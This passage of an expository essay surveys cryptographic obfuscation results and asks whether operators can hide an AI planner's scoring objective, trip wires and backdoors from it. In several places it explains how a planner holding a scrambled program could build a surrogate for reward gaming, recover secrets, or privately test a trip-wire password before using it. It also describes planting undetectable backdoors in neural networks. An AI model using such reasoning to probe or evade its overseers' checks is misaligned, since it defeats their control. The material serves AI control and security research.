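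If two rules fit every possible answer, the AI system can't tell from the answers which one is sealed. This protects very little besides the text of the rule, because a surrogate based on the wrong rule still predicts every score, which is enough for reward gaming. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that, in a fixed environment, the ambiguity in most kinds of data doesn't harm a learner trying to find an optimal policy.

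Clean comparisons are an exception because they reveal only a ranking. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C isn't enough to determine whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. Designers who release only rankings therefore withhold some information, but a planner needs that information to weigh the risk of a storm.

Ambiguity can also matter when the environment changes. Suppose a learner knows only that an action earns 5 points on average and leads to two outcomes equally often. The outcomes might be worth 8 and 2, or 5 each. If the first outcome now occurs 90% of the time, the average becomes 7.4 in one case and stays at 5 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such averages can be wrong by any amount wherever the odds have changed. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity.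 A planner with query access can address it more simply by submitting new drafts after the change.

### Why a useful score is hard to keep secret

The planner can improve a schedule step by step only if the scores follow a pattern, and methods for learning a function depend on the same regularity. Take the 128-bit secret again, but let the component report how many bits of a guess are correct. The planner can now flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the count. It has the whole secret after at most 129 queries, whereas yes-or-no answers would have taken about $10^{38}$. (The count is a weighted sum of the bits, so $d+1$ answers are enough.)

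Patterns tend to help a learner, but if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are patterned functions that no efficient learner can predict. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov studied finite automata, which are machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. An automaton can check a condition such as "no crew works three nights in a row". With membership queries, an efficient learner can predict any single automaton. But if an input has to satisfy many automata at once, no efficient learner can predict every such combination, even with these queries, assuming, for instance, that factoring certain large numbers is hard. Merging the automata into one doesn't help the learner, because the merged version of 20 automata with 5 states each can need about 95 trillion states. Angluin and Kharitonov proved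 the same limit for general logical formulas, although an efficient learner can predict formulas in which each variable appears only once.

The theorem shows only that some combinations of simple conditions are hard, so it is probably little help to designers, even though a real scheduling rule is roughly a list of simple conditions that must all hold. The proof uses combinations that carry out the decryption step of a cipher, and an operator's twenty sensible rules about shifts are unlikely to do the same.

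The designers could have the component add a pseudorandom amount between −1 and 1 to each score. No efficient attacker could then reproduce the scores exactly, but a surrogate could still predict them to within a point, which is close enough to find the telephone trick.

A more ambitious design would divide all possible draft schedules into $2^{128}$ neighbourhoods. In each one, a pseudorandom function would determine the best draft and its score, and scores would fall gradually with distance from that draft. The planner could use the scores to improve a schedule within any neighbourhood, but it couldn't predict scores in one it hadn't visited without predicting the pseudorandom function. However, these scores would poorly reflect what the operators want, because the weight given to a blackout at a hospital would depend on a secret key. A rule that reflects their wishes has to give similar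 schedules similar scores, which makes it easier for the planner to build a surrogate.

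## Why no general method can seal a program the AI system holds

Operators who keep the scoring program on their own server have to answer every query the planner sends. If they gave the planner a scrambled copy instead, it could score drafts faster and keep working during a network outage. But the planner would then have code access, and the operators would be relying on the scrambling to hide the objective.

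In 1976 Diffie and Hellman, two founders of public-key cryptography, suggested a "one-way compiler" that would scramble a readable program into an incomprehensible one. Attackers have broken many practical schemes, including the one that protected DVDs, as Barak (2016) notes in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*. A designer would therefore want a proof of security. The most natural guarantee to prove is that holding the scrambled program is no more useful than being able to query it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, show that no method can provide this guarantee for every program. They had presented a shorter version of the paper at a conference in 2001.

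### What virtual black-box obfuscation promises

Barak and colleagues ask three things of an obfuscator $O$. The scrambled program $O(C)$ must compute the same function as the original program $C$. It may be longer and slower than $C$, but only polynomially so. And for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$, a second algorithm with only query access to $C$, such that for every program $C$ the difference

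$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible in the length of $C$. The attacker reads the scrambled program and outputs one bit. The simulator knows the program's length, sends it queries, and must output 1 almost exactly as often. An obfuscator that meets all three conditions is a virtual black-box obfuscator.

The attacker's bit can answer any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether the scoring rule penalises an hour of overtime more than an hour of blackout. If the planner could answer correctly 90% of the time from the scrambled code, but no efficient simulator could do better than 60% from queries, the seal would have failed. Barak gives the example of a program that prints its author's credit card number when the input is 0. The scrambled version will print it too, which is allowed because anyone could have found the number with a query. But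 if the number appears only in a comment in the source code, the scrambled version must not reveal it.

Restricting the attacker to one bit of output makes the requirement as weak as possible. A definition that compared whole outputs would be trivially impossible to meet, because anyone who holds a scrambled program can output that program, while nobody could produce a working program for a pseudorandom function from queries alone. Barak and colleagues wanted to show that even the one-bit version fails.

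The requirement is easy to meet for some functions. If an efficient learner can reproduce a function exactly from queries, the obfuscator can run that learner on the program and output the surrogate it builds. The surrogate reveals only what queries would have revealed. A counterexample therefore has to use a function that no efficient learner can reproduce exactly from queries.

### Running one program on another

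The proof begins with two random secrets, $a$ and $b$, of 128 bits each, and two programs that contain them:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } x = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad D(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a) = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is a point function whose special answer is also secret. $D$ takes a whole program $P$ as input, runs it on $a$, and checks whether the result is $b$. Since $P$ might run forever, $D$ stops after a fixed number of steps, large enough for a scrambled version of $C$ to finish. $Z$ is a program that outputs 0 on every input.

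Suppose the planner holds a scrambled $D$ and another scrambled program, which is either $C$ or $Z$. It can find out which by running $D$ on the other program. If that program is $C$, the result is always 1. If it is $Z$, the result is 0 unless $b$ is 0, which has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of happening. The planner doesn't need to know $a$ or $b$, or to understand the code of either program. Better scrambling would not help, because any scrambled program that computes the same function as $C$ will still return $b$ when $D$ runs it on $a$.

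Now suppose the planner has only query access to both. It can try to guess $a$ by sending strings to the first component. It can also write programs and send them to $D$, but each program has only a $2^{-128}$ chance of returning $b$ on input $a$. It cannot send $C$ to $D$, because it has no code for $C$. Until it gets a nonzero answer, it sees the same responses whether the first component is $C$ or $Z$. After a billion billion queries, the chance of at least one nonzero answer is at most about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. So no efficient simulator can match an attacker who gets the answer right almost every time.

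The definition concerns one scrambled program and this attack used two, but a selector bit joins them:

$$F(0, x) = C(x), \qquad F(1, x) = D(x).$$

Someone who holds a scrambled $F$ makes two copies, fixes the selector at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. Querying $F$ is the same as querying $C$ and $D$ separately, so combining them does not help the simulator. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

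### Circuits, and the repair with encrypted bits

Cryptographers usually state such results for circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits, and the trick of running a program on itself fails there. If $C$ and $D$ are separate circuits, one can give $D$ enough input bits to take in the scrambled version of $C$, because the obfuscator can lengthen $C$ only by a limited amount. But once a selector joins them into one circuit, both halves come out of the same scrambled circuit and are about equally long. Describing a circuit takes more bits than the circuit has inputs, so if $D$ accepts a million bits, the half that computes $C$ is longer than a million bits and $D$ cannot take it as input. Enlarging $D$ doesn't help, because it enlarges both halves.

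Barak and colleagues get round this by letting the attacker feed $C$ to $D$ one gate at a time. Their new $D$ contains a secret encryption key and does three jobs:

1. It gives out an encryption of each of the 128 bits of $a$.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result in encrypted form.
3. Given 128 encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns $a$ if they spell out $b$.

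The attacker asks for the encrypted bits of $a$ and then works through the gates of the scrambled $C$, using the second job to compute each one. The last gate gives it an encryption of $b$, because $C(a) = b$. It submits this to the third job and gets $a$ back unencrypted. If the scrambled circuit has a million gates, the attack uses $D$ 1,000,129 times, and each use runs that circuit once. The total is about a trillion gate operations, which a laptop could do in less than a day.

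With query access alone, the planner can get the same encrypted bits and combine them as it likes. But it has no list of gates to work through, and the component that computes $C$ accepts only unencrypted inputs. The encryption itself is simple. To encrypt a bit $m$, choose a random string $r$ and publish

$$(r,\; f_K(r) \oplus m),$$

where $f_K$ is a pseudorandom function with key $K$ and a one-bit answer, and $\oplus$ flips $m$ when that answer is 1. Without the key, the second part looks like a coin toss. The second job may seem risky, since it decrypts bits for anyone who asks. However, it returns only new encryptions, and Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker could hardly tell if every one of those replies were an encryption of 0.

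This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, because pseudorandom functions require them. The assumption is unnecessary for obfuscators that run in polynomial time, because any such obfuscator would provide a one-way function. It could scramble a point function whose special answer is a single secret bit. The scrambling would be easy to carry out, but recovering the bit from the result would violate the obfuscator's guarantee. With that one-way function, the counterexample applies and rules the obfuscator out.

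### A scoring program that no scrambling protects

Barak and colleagues then add a third part to the circuit. When the input is $a$, this part outputs all of $D$ and a further secret. An attacker who has found $a$ can now reconstruct the complete original source from any program that computes the same function. An efficient attacker with only query access cannot tell the further secret from random bits.

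The grid's operators could build such an objective as a program that scores schedules as usual but prints their private notes on the rule if someone submits a 128-bit maintenance code instead of a schedule. The program also performs the three jobs of $D$, with the code as $a$. With only query access, the planner might learn to predict the scores, but it would have to guess the code to see the notes. With a scrambled copy, it could compute the code and print the notes. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time would not help, because the attack works on every program that behaves the same way.

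The theorem therefore means that designers cannot run an arbitrary scoring program through a general-purpose obfuscator and count on the virtual black-box guarantee. A particular objective may still be possible to seal. An ordinary scoring program contains nothing like $D$, and the proof offers no attack on it. The theorem also does not show that secrets leak when the AI system can only query the program, and the proof depends on them staying safe in that case. It does not rule out weaker guarantees, including indistinguishability obfuscation.

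The attack on circuits works only because the attacker can take the scrambled circuit apart. Barak and colleagues also describe an imaginary world in which circuit obfuscators exist. Everyone there can use one public service that encodes a program as a random-looking string, and another that runs an encoded program on any input. An attacker cannot split the string into gates, and the string is useless without the second service. For the grid, this would amount to keeping the program on the operators' server.

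### The complaint that the counterexample is contrived

No operator has a reason to put $D$ inside a scoring program. Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived", and they ask whether obfuscation might be possible for a restricted class of programs that still includes useful ones. Several extensions in their paper rule out some of the candidate classes.

Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help much. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, the counterexample fits into a circuit with a fixed number of layers, however long the secrets are. Each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a unit in a basic neural network. In general, the counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class of programs too simple to contain it would also exclude much useful cryptography.

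An obfuscator that sometimes makes mistakes fails too. Suppose it has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a wrong answer on each input. Those mistakes could fall exactly where the attack queries $D$, since the queries depend on the gates of the scrambled circuit. To prevent this, Barak and colleagues change $D$ so that the attacker can replace every encrypted bit with a fresh random encryption of the same bit. Then only the two underlying bits and the operation in each query still depend on the circuit. There are $2 \times 2 \times 16 = 64$ combinations of these, so the chance of a mistake at any one gate is at most 64 in a billion. Over a million gates, the attack fails at most about 6% of the time. Barak and colleagues leave open whether an obfuscator could succeed if it only had to be right on most inputs drawn from a fixed distribution.

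A signature scheme can be secure by the usual definition even though anyone can extract the signing key from any program that signs. In one such scheme, every signature also includes the output of an unsealable program run on the message, and the signing key masked with a secret string from that program's source. People who see only signatures cannot remove the mask, but someone who holds the signing program can reconstruct the unsealable program's source, read the string and recover the key. Similar constructions work for private-key ciphers and pseudorandom functions. So no general tool can turn every secure private-key cipher into a public-key one by scrambling its encryption program, which was the use Diffie and Hellman had in mind.

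This partly answers the complaint, because it shows that being secure does not by itself make a standard cryptographic program safe to scramble. But Barak and colleagues designed these schemes to fail when scrambled, and the designer of a different cipher could reasonably say that the result doesn't apply to it.

### Attackers who know something else

In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai took up the complaint in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*. They looked for natural programs that resist sealing and found them by giving the attacker side information along with the scrambled program. The simulator gets the same side information, so the comparison stays fair.

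They argue that attackers have side information in almost any real use. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob a scrambled program that decrypts only her emails about travel, and a month later gives him another that decrypts only her emails about recruiting. Both programs contain her secret key, so when Bob studies one, the other gives him side information that depends on the same secret. A planner that receives an updated scoring program every month is in a similar position. Side information can also be independent of the secret, as it would be if Bob's other program came from Carol and contained her own key.

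Their argument uses the fact that a scrambled program is short. Take a pseudorandom function with one-bit answers, and suppose that its scrambled program is a million bits long. Fix a list of two million inputs. The scrambled program describes the two million answers in a million bits. Someone with query access can ask for all of those answers, but a table of them is twice as long as the program and cannot be shortened efficiently. If the answers were truly random, the chance that any program of up to a million bits reproduced them would be below $2^{-999{,}999}$. An efficient method that found such a program from queries would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one.

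The side information is a gatekeeper program that holds a secret bit and releases it only if someone submits a program of at most a million bits that answers correctly on the whole list. Someone who holds the scrambled program can submit it and get the bit, but an attacker limited to queries has no correct program short enough to submit.

This argument works only if the gatekeeper is sealed too, because the attacker can also read its code. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore prove that at least one of two classes of programs is impossible to seal against dependent side information. The first consists of gatekeepers of this general kind. The second consists of all function families whose answers are incompressible in this way, a property they call super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. It includes all pseudorandom functions, as well as secure encryption and randomised signature programs that get their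 random choices from a pseudorandom function.

Their result for independent side information has no such alternative, but it covers fewer programs. It applies to programs that answer only when the user also supplies the solution to a puzzle. For example, a program might sign a work order only if the request includes a staff roster that satisfies a long list of constraints. The puzzles must come from an NP-complete problem, one at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

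*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for all circuits, then no circuit family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a virtual black-box obfuscator that stays secure when the attacker has side information. This holds even when the side information depends only on the family's public design and not on the key. Progress toward indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind of sealing, is therefore evidence against virtual black-box obfuscation in this setting.

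They also found a problem that doesn't involve side information. The original definition requires that a simulator exist for each attacker, but not that there be a way to find it. Someone might therefore break the seal in practice without giving anyone a method for solving the hard problem the seal was supposed to rest on. A more useful definition would require one universal simulator, which takes any attacker's code and achieves the same result using only queries. Under the same assumption, the same families cannot meet this definition either.

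These results concern natural programs, but their proofs use side information constructed for the purpose. An old score log or last month's scoring program is not a gatekeeper. In the dependent case, whoever builds a gatekeeper that releases some fact about the scoring rule must already know that fact and could tell the planner directly. The practical lesson for hiding an objective is probably modest. Designers who rely on a security proof should check that it allows for whatever else the planner will hold, and for many cryptographic programs no proof can allow for everything the planner might hold.

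The argument does not apply to functions with compressible answers. One example is a scoring rule with a good surrogate, although queries would reveal its scores anyway. Another is a point function, because a program that always answers "no" will match it on almost any list of inputs. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator that works for point functions also withstands independent side information. Their impossibility results therefore do not rule out a sealed password check or a trip wire with a long random trigger, as long as nothing else the planner holds depends on the same secret.

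### Sealing a program in a quantum state

All of these attacks need a scrambled program that the attacker can run repeatedly and use as an input. Encoding the program in a quantum state might prevent this, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually disturbs it. Alagic and Fefferman (2016), in *On quantum obfuscation*, studied obfuscators that output such states. Assuming that quantum computers cannot invert some one-way functions, they proved that virtual black-box obfuscation is still impossible if the attacker can obtain more than one output of the obfuscator, or if the output is a quantum circuit, which its holder can reuse. They left open the case of a single state that the attacker cannot copy.

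In *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits*, Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues (2020) showed that no general method can seal an ordinary, non-quantum program, even by encoding it in a quantum state. Their result assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve the learning with errors problem, which is to recover a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error. Because an ordinary program always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can copy the answer without disturbing the state, then run the computation backwards to restore the state for another use.

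The attacker still has to run the program on encrypted bits, which might permanently ruin the quantum state, so Alagic and colleagues arrange the attack to put this step last. They also use a newer kind of encryption that lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key holder's help. Their unsealable programs therefore don't need the second of $D$'s three jobs and are somewhat simpler than those of Barak and colleagues, though still artificial. When they wrote, nobody knew of a class of programs that could be sealed in a quantum state but not in ordinary scrambled code.

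## What indistinguishability obfuscation hides, and which objectives can be sealed

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker kind of sealing, which their impossibility theorem does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) has to hide only which of several equivalent programs it was given. If one could be built, the grid's operators could use it to scramble their scoring program before handing it to the planner, but only some of the program's secrets would be safe.

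### Equivalent programs

Like a virtual black-box obfuscator, an indistinguishability obfuscator $O$ must preserve what a program computes and may lengthen it only polynomially. The third condition is different. For every two equally long circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ that compute the same function, and for every efficient attacker $A$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C_1)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2)) = 1]\right|$$

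must be negligible. The definition does not mention query access at all.

*How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Waters and Sahai, 2013) gives $a(b+c)$ and $ab+ac$ as an example of two equivalent circuits. Suppose the grid's scoring program deducts 3 points for each hour of blackout, which its code calculates as 2 for lost revenue plus 1 for complaints. A program that used 1 for lost revenue and 2 for complaints would always give the same scores, so the planner cannot work out from the scrambled program which breakdown the operators used. The planner can still find out that the program deducts 3 points per hour, and the definition would allow the scrambled program to display that number.

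An extreme case shows how weak the guarantee is. An obfuscator could go through all programs from the shortest up and output the first one that computes the right function. Its output would be the same for any two equivalent programs, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell which one went in. But that output would also be the most compact statement of the rule. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) remark in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that for some functions this reveals a great deal.

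No one knows how to do that search quickly. It would be quick if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. In that case efficient iO would exist, but one-way functions and pseudorandom functions would not. So iO alone cannot guarantee that any secret is safe. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, proved that efficient iO implies one-way functions under one modest extra assumption, that there is a problem in NP which every efficient randomised algorithm fails to solve at all but finitely many input lengths.

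### As good as any other program

Goldwasser and Rothblum looked for a definition that specifies more directly what stays hidden. They call an obfuscator $O$ best-possible if the scrambled program leaks no more than any other program of similar size for the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner $L$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, whenever $C_1$ and $C_2$ are equally long and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell $L(O(C_1))$ from $S(C_2)$. The simulator gets a whole program, not just answers to queries as in the virtual black-box definition.

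For efficient obfuscators, this definition is equivalent to iO. If $O$ is an indistinguishability obfuscator, the simulator can compute $O(C_2)$ and run the learner on it. The learner's output cannot differ noticeably between $O(C_1)$ and $O(C_2)$, because the difference could be used to tell them apart. $O$ must be efficient here because the simulator has to run it. Conversely, suppose $O$ is best-possible, and consider a learner that outputs the scrambled program it receives. Then $O(C_1)$ and $O(C_2)$ are both indistinguishable from $S(C_2)$, and therefore from each other.

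The equivalence means that the operators don't have to know how to write a program that hides its secrets well. Suppose an expert could write the scoring rule as a circuit of a million gates from which no efficient attacker could extract a certain override code. The operators write a plain version with 10,000 gates, add 990,000 gates that do nothing, and scramble it. An efficient attacker cannot tell the result from a scrambled copy of the expert's circuit. That copy reveals nothing beyond what the expert's circuit does, since anyone with the circuit could scramble it themselves, so the operators' version hides the override code too. Bitansky and colleagues state the general result that every indistinguishability obfuscator hides whatever some obfuscator can hide. The operators still have to guess how many gates to add.

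Indistinguishability obfuscation can't hide a secret that every program computing the same function reveals. The unsealable programs of Barak and colleagues have such a secret, their own source code, which an attacker can reconstruct from any program that behaves the same way. The weights of a weighted sum can't be hidden either, because an attacker can compute them from a few outputs.

Sometimes the secret is visible only because of the form a program takes. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input's bits in a fixed order, each at most once. Every function has a unique smallest diagram that can be found efficiently, so an obfuscator that outputs this diagram meets the iO definition perfectly. But for a point function with the secret 1011, the smallest diagram checks whether the first bit is 1, the second 0, the third 1 and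 the fourth 1, and outputs "no" at the first mismatch, so anyone can read the secret off it. The result applies only if the output must be such a diagram, and an ordinary program may hide the secret better.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also asked whether the guarantee could hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They studied formulas made up of conditions that must all hold, where each condition involves at most three yes-or-no facts. A scheduling rule can easily have this form. If an efficient obfuscator could protect all such formulas against unlimited attackers, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely. A general-purpose seal on such rules therefore has to rely on limits to the planner's computing power.

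### How a program can contain a key without revealing it

The definition of iO doesn't mention keys, but Sahai and Waters found a way to protect them by combining iO with one-way functions. Their slides describe the method, punctured programming, as surgically removing key elements of a program without changing its input-output behavior.

Suppose the operators want every copy of the planner to file reports that only they can read. They choose a secret key $K$ for a pseudorandom function $F$ and give the planner a scrambled encryption program that contains it. The program also uses a public pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a random 128-bit seed $r$ into 256 bits that no efficient attacker can tell from random ones. For a message $m$, the program outputs

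$$(y,\; F_K(y) \oplus m), \qquad y = G(r),$$

where $\oplus$ flips bits as in the cipher of Barak and colleagues. The operators can compute $F_K(y)$ and undo the flips. A planner that intercepts another copy's report holds a program with $K$ somewhere inside it, but it should not be able to do the same.

The proof uses a punctured key, which computes $F_K$ on every input except one. The value at that input looks random even to someone who holds the punctured key. In a standard design, $K$ is the top of a binary tree, each value determines the two below it, and the function's answers are at the bottom. To leave out one answer, the operators withhold $K$ and give out the 256 values that branch off the path to that answer, which determine all the other answers.

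Let the intercepted report be $(y^*, F_K(y^*) \oplus m^*)$. The proof changes the situation in three steps:

1. Replace $y^*$ with 256 truly random bits. The attacker can't notice, because outputs of $G$ look random. But $G$ has at most $2^{128}$ outputs among $2^{256}$ possible strings, so the chance that the new $y^*$ is one of them is at most $2^{-128}$. The encryption program now almost certainly never needs $F_K(y^*)$, whatever seed it gets.
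2. Replace $K$ in the program with a key punctured at $y^*$. The program still gives the same output on every input. With padding to equal length, iO guarantees that the attacker can't tell the scrambled versions apart.
3. Replace $F_K(y^*)$ in the report with fresh random bits. Someone who holds only the punctured key can't notice this either.

After the third step, random bits that appear nowhere else mask the message, so the report contains no information about it. An efficient attacker that could read real reports would notice at least one of the three changes. The operators scramble the program with the full key, and the punctured version appears only in the proof.

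No tool can turn every secure private-key cipher into a public-key one in this way, but iO can for this cipher because it is designed so that the encryption program does not need $F_K(y^*)$. A scoring program, by contrast, must return a score for any draft the planner submits, so it needs every draft's score.

### Secret targets that can be sealed

For some kinds of function, cryptographers can achieve stronger guarantees than iO, including virtual black-box security. The simplest are point functions, for which Goldwasser and Rothblum summarise two early results. Canetti (1997) sealed point functions, even against attackers with side information, under a strong form of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The ordinary form of the assumption is that someone who sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ cannot tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element of the same group. Wee (2005) sealed point functions using one-way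 permutations that are extremely hard to invert.

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai analysed a simpler version, which resembles the way a website stores a password. The program contains $R(p)$, where $p$ is the secret and $R$ is a public scrambling function, and it accepts $x$ if $R(x) = R(p)$. The security proof treats $R$ as a truly random function, but no real program can be one.

Sealing doesn't protect a guessable secret, because a planner that holds the program can test any number of guesses. At a billion guesses per second, it would find a random 40-bit secret in about nine minutes on average, compared with 17 years at a thousand per second. A random 128-bit secret would still be too long to guess.

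A much larger class became possible in 2017. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, showed how to seal any program of the form

$$CC[f, y](x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is any efficiently computable function and $y$ is a secret target. The scrambled program reveals nothing about $f$ or $y$ except their sizes. The proof assumes, like that of Alagic and colleagues, that learning with errors (LWE) is a hard problem. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and according to Wichs and Zirdelis nobody had previously sealed any expressive class of programs, in any meaningful sense, under a standard assumption.

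The guarantee requires the target $y$ to have enough pseudo-entropy given $f$, meaning that even someone who knows $f$ cannot distinguish $y$ from a value drawn from a very large range of possibilities. Side information does not break the guarantee as long as the target stays this unpredictable.

Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently reached essentially the same result in *Lockable Obfuscation* (2017). Their version releases a stored message when $f(x)$ equals a random "lock value". Until then, an attacker learns only the lengths of the program and the message. Wichs and Zirdelis also have a version that releases a message.

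A compute-and-compare program can check, for example, whether 100 facts about a schedule each have a specified value. Operators could seal this check if they chose the values at random. But a planner would try a realistic target such as "no blackouts and no overtime" early on, so sealing the check would not hide it.

### What a sealed target can do for a planner

An objective that scores 1 when the state matches a secret target $y$ and 0 otherwise fits the definition exactly, but it is useless for finding a good schedule. If the target is unpredictable, the planner gets 0 for every draft it can think of, just as it would from a program that always outputs 0. Wichs and Zirdelis acknowledge that this may seem strange, but answer that the program is meant for users who know something extra about $y$ and can find an input that scores 1. For those users, the sealing provides no meaningful security.

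The extra knowledge could come from the operators. Wichs and Zirdelis describe a sealed program that decrypts a ciphertext and checks whether it contains a secret phrase. The operators could give the planner such a program as its objective, inspect the finished maintenance work, and send an encryption of the phrase if they are satisfied. The planner could not forge this ciphertext or extract the decryption key from the program. But the operators would be the ones judging the work, and the program would only check that they had approved it. The planner also could not use the program to compare drafts.

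A trip wire seems to suit this kind of sealing better, since the planner doesn't need guidance from it. The operators might leave a random password in a file that the planner has no reason to open, and seal a program that raises the alarm when someone uses the password. A planner that had not opened the file could not discover which input triggers the alarm. But a planner with its own copy of the program could open the file, test the password privately, and see that it triggers the alarm before trying it anywhere else. So the operators would do better to keep this check on their own server.

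These guarantees don't cover graded scores. The operators could try to build a graded scorer from 100 compute-and-compare programs, one for each score from 1 to 100. To seal the program for a score of 62, they would need drafts worth 62 to be practically impossible to find. But the planner finds such drafts in its ordinary work, and it must do so for the scores to guide it.

The operators could still scramble a graded rule with iO, which would hide the breakdown of the 3-point penalty but not the penalty itself. They could also add a sealed clause, which gives 50 points for a valid certificate, to an ordinary graded score that they assume the planner can reproduce. This would protect a secret inside the objective, but the planner could still search the rest of the rule for loopholes.

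### Properties that nobody can find in a neural network

A component that scores an AI system's work is often a neural network. Anyone who holds the network can read its weights (the numbers set by training), but they are hard to interpret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), proves that some properties of a network can stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights. It studies backdoors, hidden changes that make a network behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network that approves loans. If the firm plants a backdoor, it can sell applicants a small change to their details, such as a few digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

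The first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. Under this assumption, anyone who trains a network, by any method, can add a backdoor that an efficient inspector with query access cannot detect. The altered network treats part of each input as a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes its answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient inspector can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original, even by reading its weights, although reading them might reveal the signature check.

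The second theorem shows how to also hide the backdoor's existence, but only in certain simple networks. These have one hidden layer with random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, planting a hidden pattern in them. Adding the secret key to any input reverses the network's decision. If standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient inspector who sees the weights and the training data can tell this network from an honest one. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

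Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer can combine the strengths of both designs in a natural training procedure. They note that iO's guarantees are too weak to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the code. iO guarantees that two obfuscated programs are indistinguishable only if the programs compute the same function, and a network with a backdoor computes a different function from one without.

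Both theorems show that a network can contain a hidden switch that its owner can operate, and still give the same ordinary answers. An objective is supposed to affect ordinary answers, so neither theorem shows that a network's general scoring rule can be hidden.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An inspector may have an easier task if it already has the suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game. An attacker chooses a function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker next chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. A defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.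 For a trip wire in a scoring rule, the operators are the attacker and the planner is the defender.

A defender with unlimited computing power can be right with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For rules that accept or reject a schedule according to a weighted sum of 2,000 features, $d$ is 2,001.

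To reach this limit, the defender relearns the function from a small random sample and checks whether the relearned version gives the same answer on the suspicious input. A small enough sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the relearned function resembles the original. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If $d$ is 2,001 and the attacker can alter one input in ten million, samples of two million are small enough, and Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's error is at most about 0.3%.

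Relearning can take exponential time in general. But if an efficient algorithm can approximately learn every function in the class, the defender can use it to relearn efficiently, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This makes it harder to hide a trip wire in a useful scoring rule. If the planner's surrogate predicts 68 for a draft and the sealed component returns 18, the planner has good reason to avoid that draft. However, the theorem assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Operators who choose their trip wire before they write the rule have more freedom, and Christiano and colleagues show that without this assumption the defender can do no better than guess, even for very simple classes.

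If one-way functions and iO exist, efficient defenders fail for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof is another use of punctured programming. The attacker starts with a scrambled program for a pseudorandom function with a one-bit answer. To alter it, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, stores the opposite of the correct answer for that input, and scrambles the result. A third program, used only in the proof, has the same punctured key but stores the correct answer. It computes the same function as the original, so iO makes their scrambled versions indistinguishable. It differs from the altered program only in the stored bit, which looks random to anyone with the punctured key. The defender therefore can't tell the original from the altered version, even when given the trigger $x^*$.

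That trip wire is safe because no efficient defender can predict the correct answer. The operators would have to build the trip wire into a function that looks random, and such a function would score schedules poorly.

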